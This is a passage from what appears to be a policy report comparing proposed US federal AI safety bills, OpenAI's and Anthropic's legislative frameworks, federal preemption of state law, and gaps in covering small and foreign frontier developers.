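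Several choices that the report regards as still open would affect convergence. California has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for comparing companies. If California expected every framework to name the attacker, the baseline and the test behind each threshold, Alder and Birch could still choose different answers, but Birch could no longer hide the difference by writing "appropriate". The Carnegie group considers SB 53 insufficient and wants stronger arrangements for evaluating models, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research.

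### Bills that would set common standards

In the United States, the federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 White House order let companies give the government access to models before release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

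Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or outside use. Models would have to meet safety standards that the government sets.
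- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and would rely on independent organizations for the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, in its revised form, also relies on independent organizations but has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would do most to make companies' practices alike. Under state laws, each company tests its models against thresholds it chose itself. Under this bill, government evaluators could hold every company to the same standard, with the same consequence for failing. Rep. Sara Jacobs wants a system in which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", and the sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

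The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable. If CAISI set a limit of three times the normal pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to stay within it, even though their own thresholds for automated AI research differ. CAISI would first need an agreed way to measure the pace, and none exists yet.

Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the rate Anthropic has revised its policy since 2023, it could publish about four new versions in that time. The bill also has only one Republican sponsor so far. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Parekh (2026), in the technology industry newsletter *AI*, points out that a federal law still needs the president's signature.

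### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on June 2, 2026. It would turn the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law that replaces them, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release, and outside auditors would check each year whether a company had followed its safety framework.

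Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed each provision of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology. She found that its most important requirements depend on methods and definitions that don't yet exist. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI that improves itself, and the blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although several of its duties rely on the term. Such definitions can take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

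Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could release its model if CAISI did not finish evaluating it by the deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI could test four models in a quarter and companies finished six, two could be released without a completed evaluation. The annual audits would not create a common threshold either, because auditors would mainly compare each company's conduct with its own framework.

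Eight days later, Anthropic published its own framework for legislation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It goes beyond the California and New York laws by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Companies would publish the reports at least every six months, according to The Decoder. The government could block risky models, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Congress would override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

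A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers leaked in October, and it was much weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might cause, but did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If so, mandatory audits could lead companies to the same low standard.

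Anthropic conceded that the draft's language on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim thought the company was protecting itself against a hostile administration. That may be a reasonable fear, but a bill that limits the government's power over Anthropic would also limit its power over every other developer.

In his November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, returned to a stronger position and proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. According to Parekh, the government could block a training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would also manage capability thresholds, and a model that reached a threshold without matching safety and security measures could not go ahead.

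This is an if-then commitment in which a public agency sets both the condition and the response. It would apply the same thresholds to every company under the agency's jurisdiction, which no existing law does. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Parekh reports that he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap on computing would slow careful and careless developers equally.

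Amodei also believes that a company can improve its rivals' practices by setting an example. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, and says those employers often become more interested in that practice. Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow some of his principles, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

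### Should federal law replace state law?

A federal law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or a single national rule that overrides state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their original FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules by setting uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

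Meeting several sets of reporting rules takes effort that companies could spend on safety. After a serious cybersecurity breach, a company might have 72 hours to report to New York, five days under the EU code, and 15 days to report to California, and each has its own definition of what to report. A single deadline and form would remove most of this extra work without lowering any standard. California has already prepared for this, since it can accept a report made under federal rules if those rules are at least as strict as its own.

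Khan objects to replacing state law altogether because Congress can cancel SB 53 in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop the tests that would take its place. In between, companies would have neither the old duties nor the new ones. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to set a strong federal floor and let states go beyond it. All three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared in December leave stronger state laws in place, and Amodei now also wants federal law to be mainly a floor. A federal floor would guarantee a minimum and allow some differences above it.

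### Small companies and foreign developers

Mandatory testing also costs more, relative to revenue, for a new company than for an established one. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Whether they shut out start-ups depends on which companies they cover and who pays for them, and OpenAI's blueprint doesn't settle either question. California and New York reduce the problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from their laws' main duties.

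The exemption leaves a gap, because a small company can still build a dangerous model. DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for about $6 million, and CSIS thinks a Michigan bill set its cost limit at $5 million with such models in mind. New York considered covering models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but dropped the idea. That rule would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. The EU has a more flexible power to designate individual models, but someone must notice the danger before the EU can use it.

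Foreign developers are even harder to reach. SB 53's definitions don't exempt them, and Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, so it could fall under the law if it trained a large enough model. But California would struggle to make a company in Hangzhou follow a framework, and fining a developer would not undo the release of a model's weights.

In the earlier example, a law that made Birch match Alder's safeguards but could not reach Cedar would have cut the number of successful attacks from 74 to 10 in 100 before Cedar released its unprotected open-weight model. After the release, the same law would cut the number only from about 95 to about 91. Amodei intends his principles for other countries' laws too. Unless some of those countries adopt similar laws, a strict American or European threshold will protect people mainly while the most dangerous models come from companies those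 governments can regulate.
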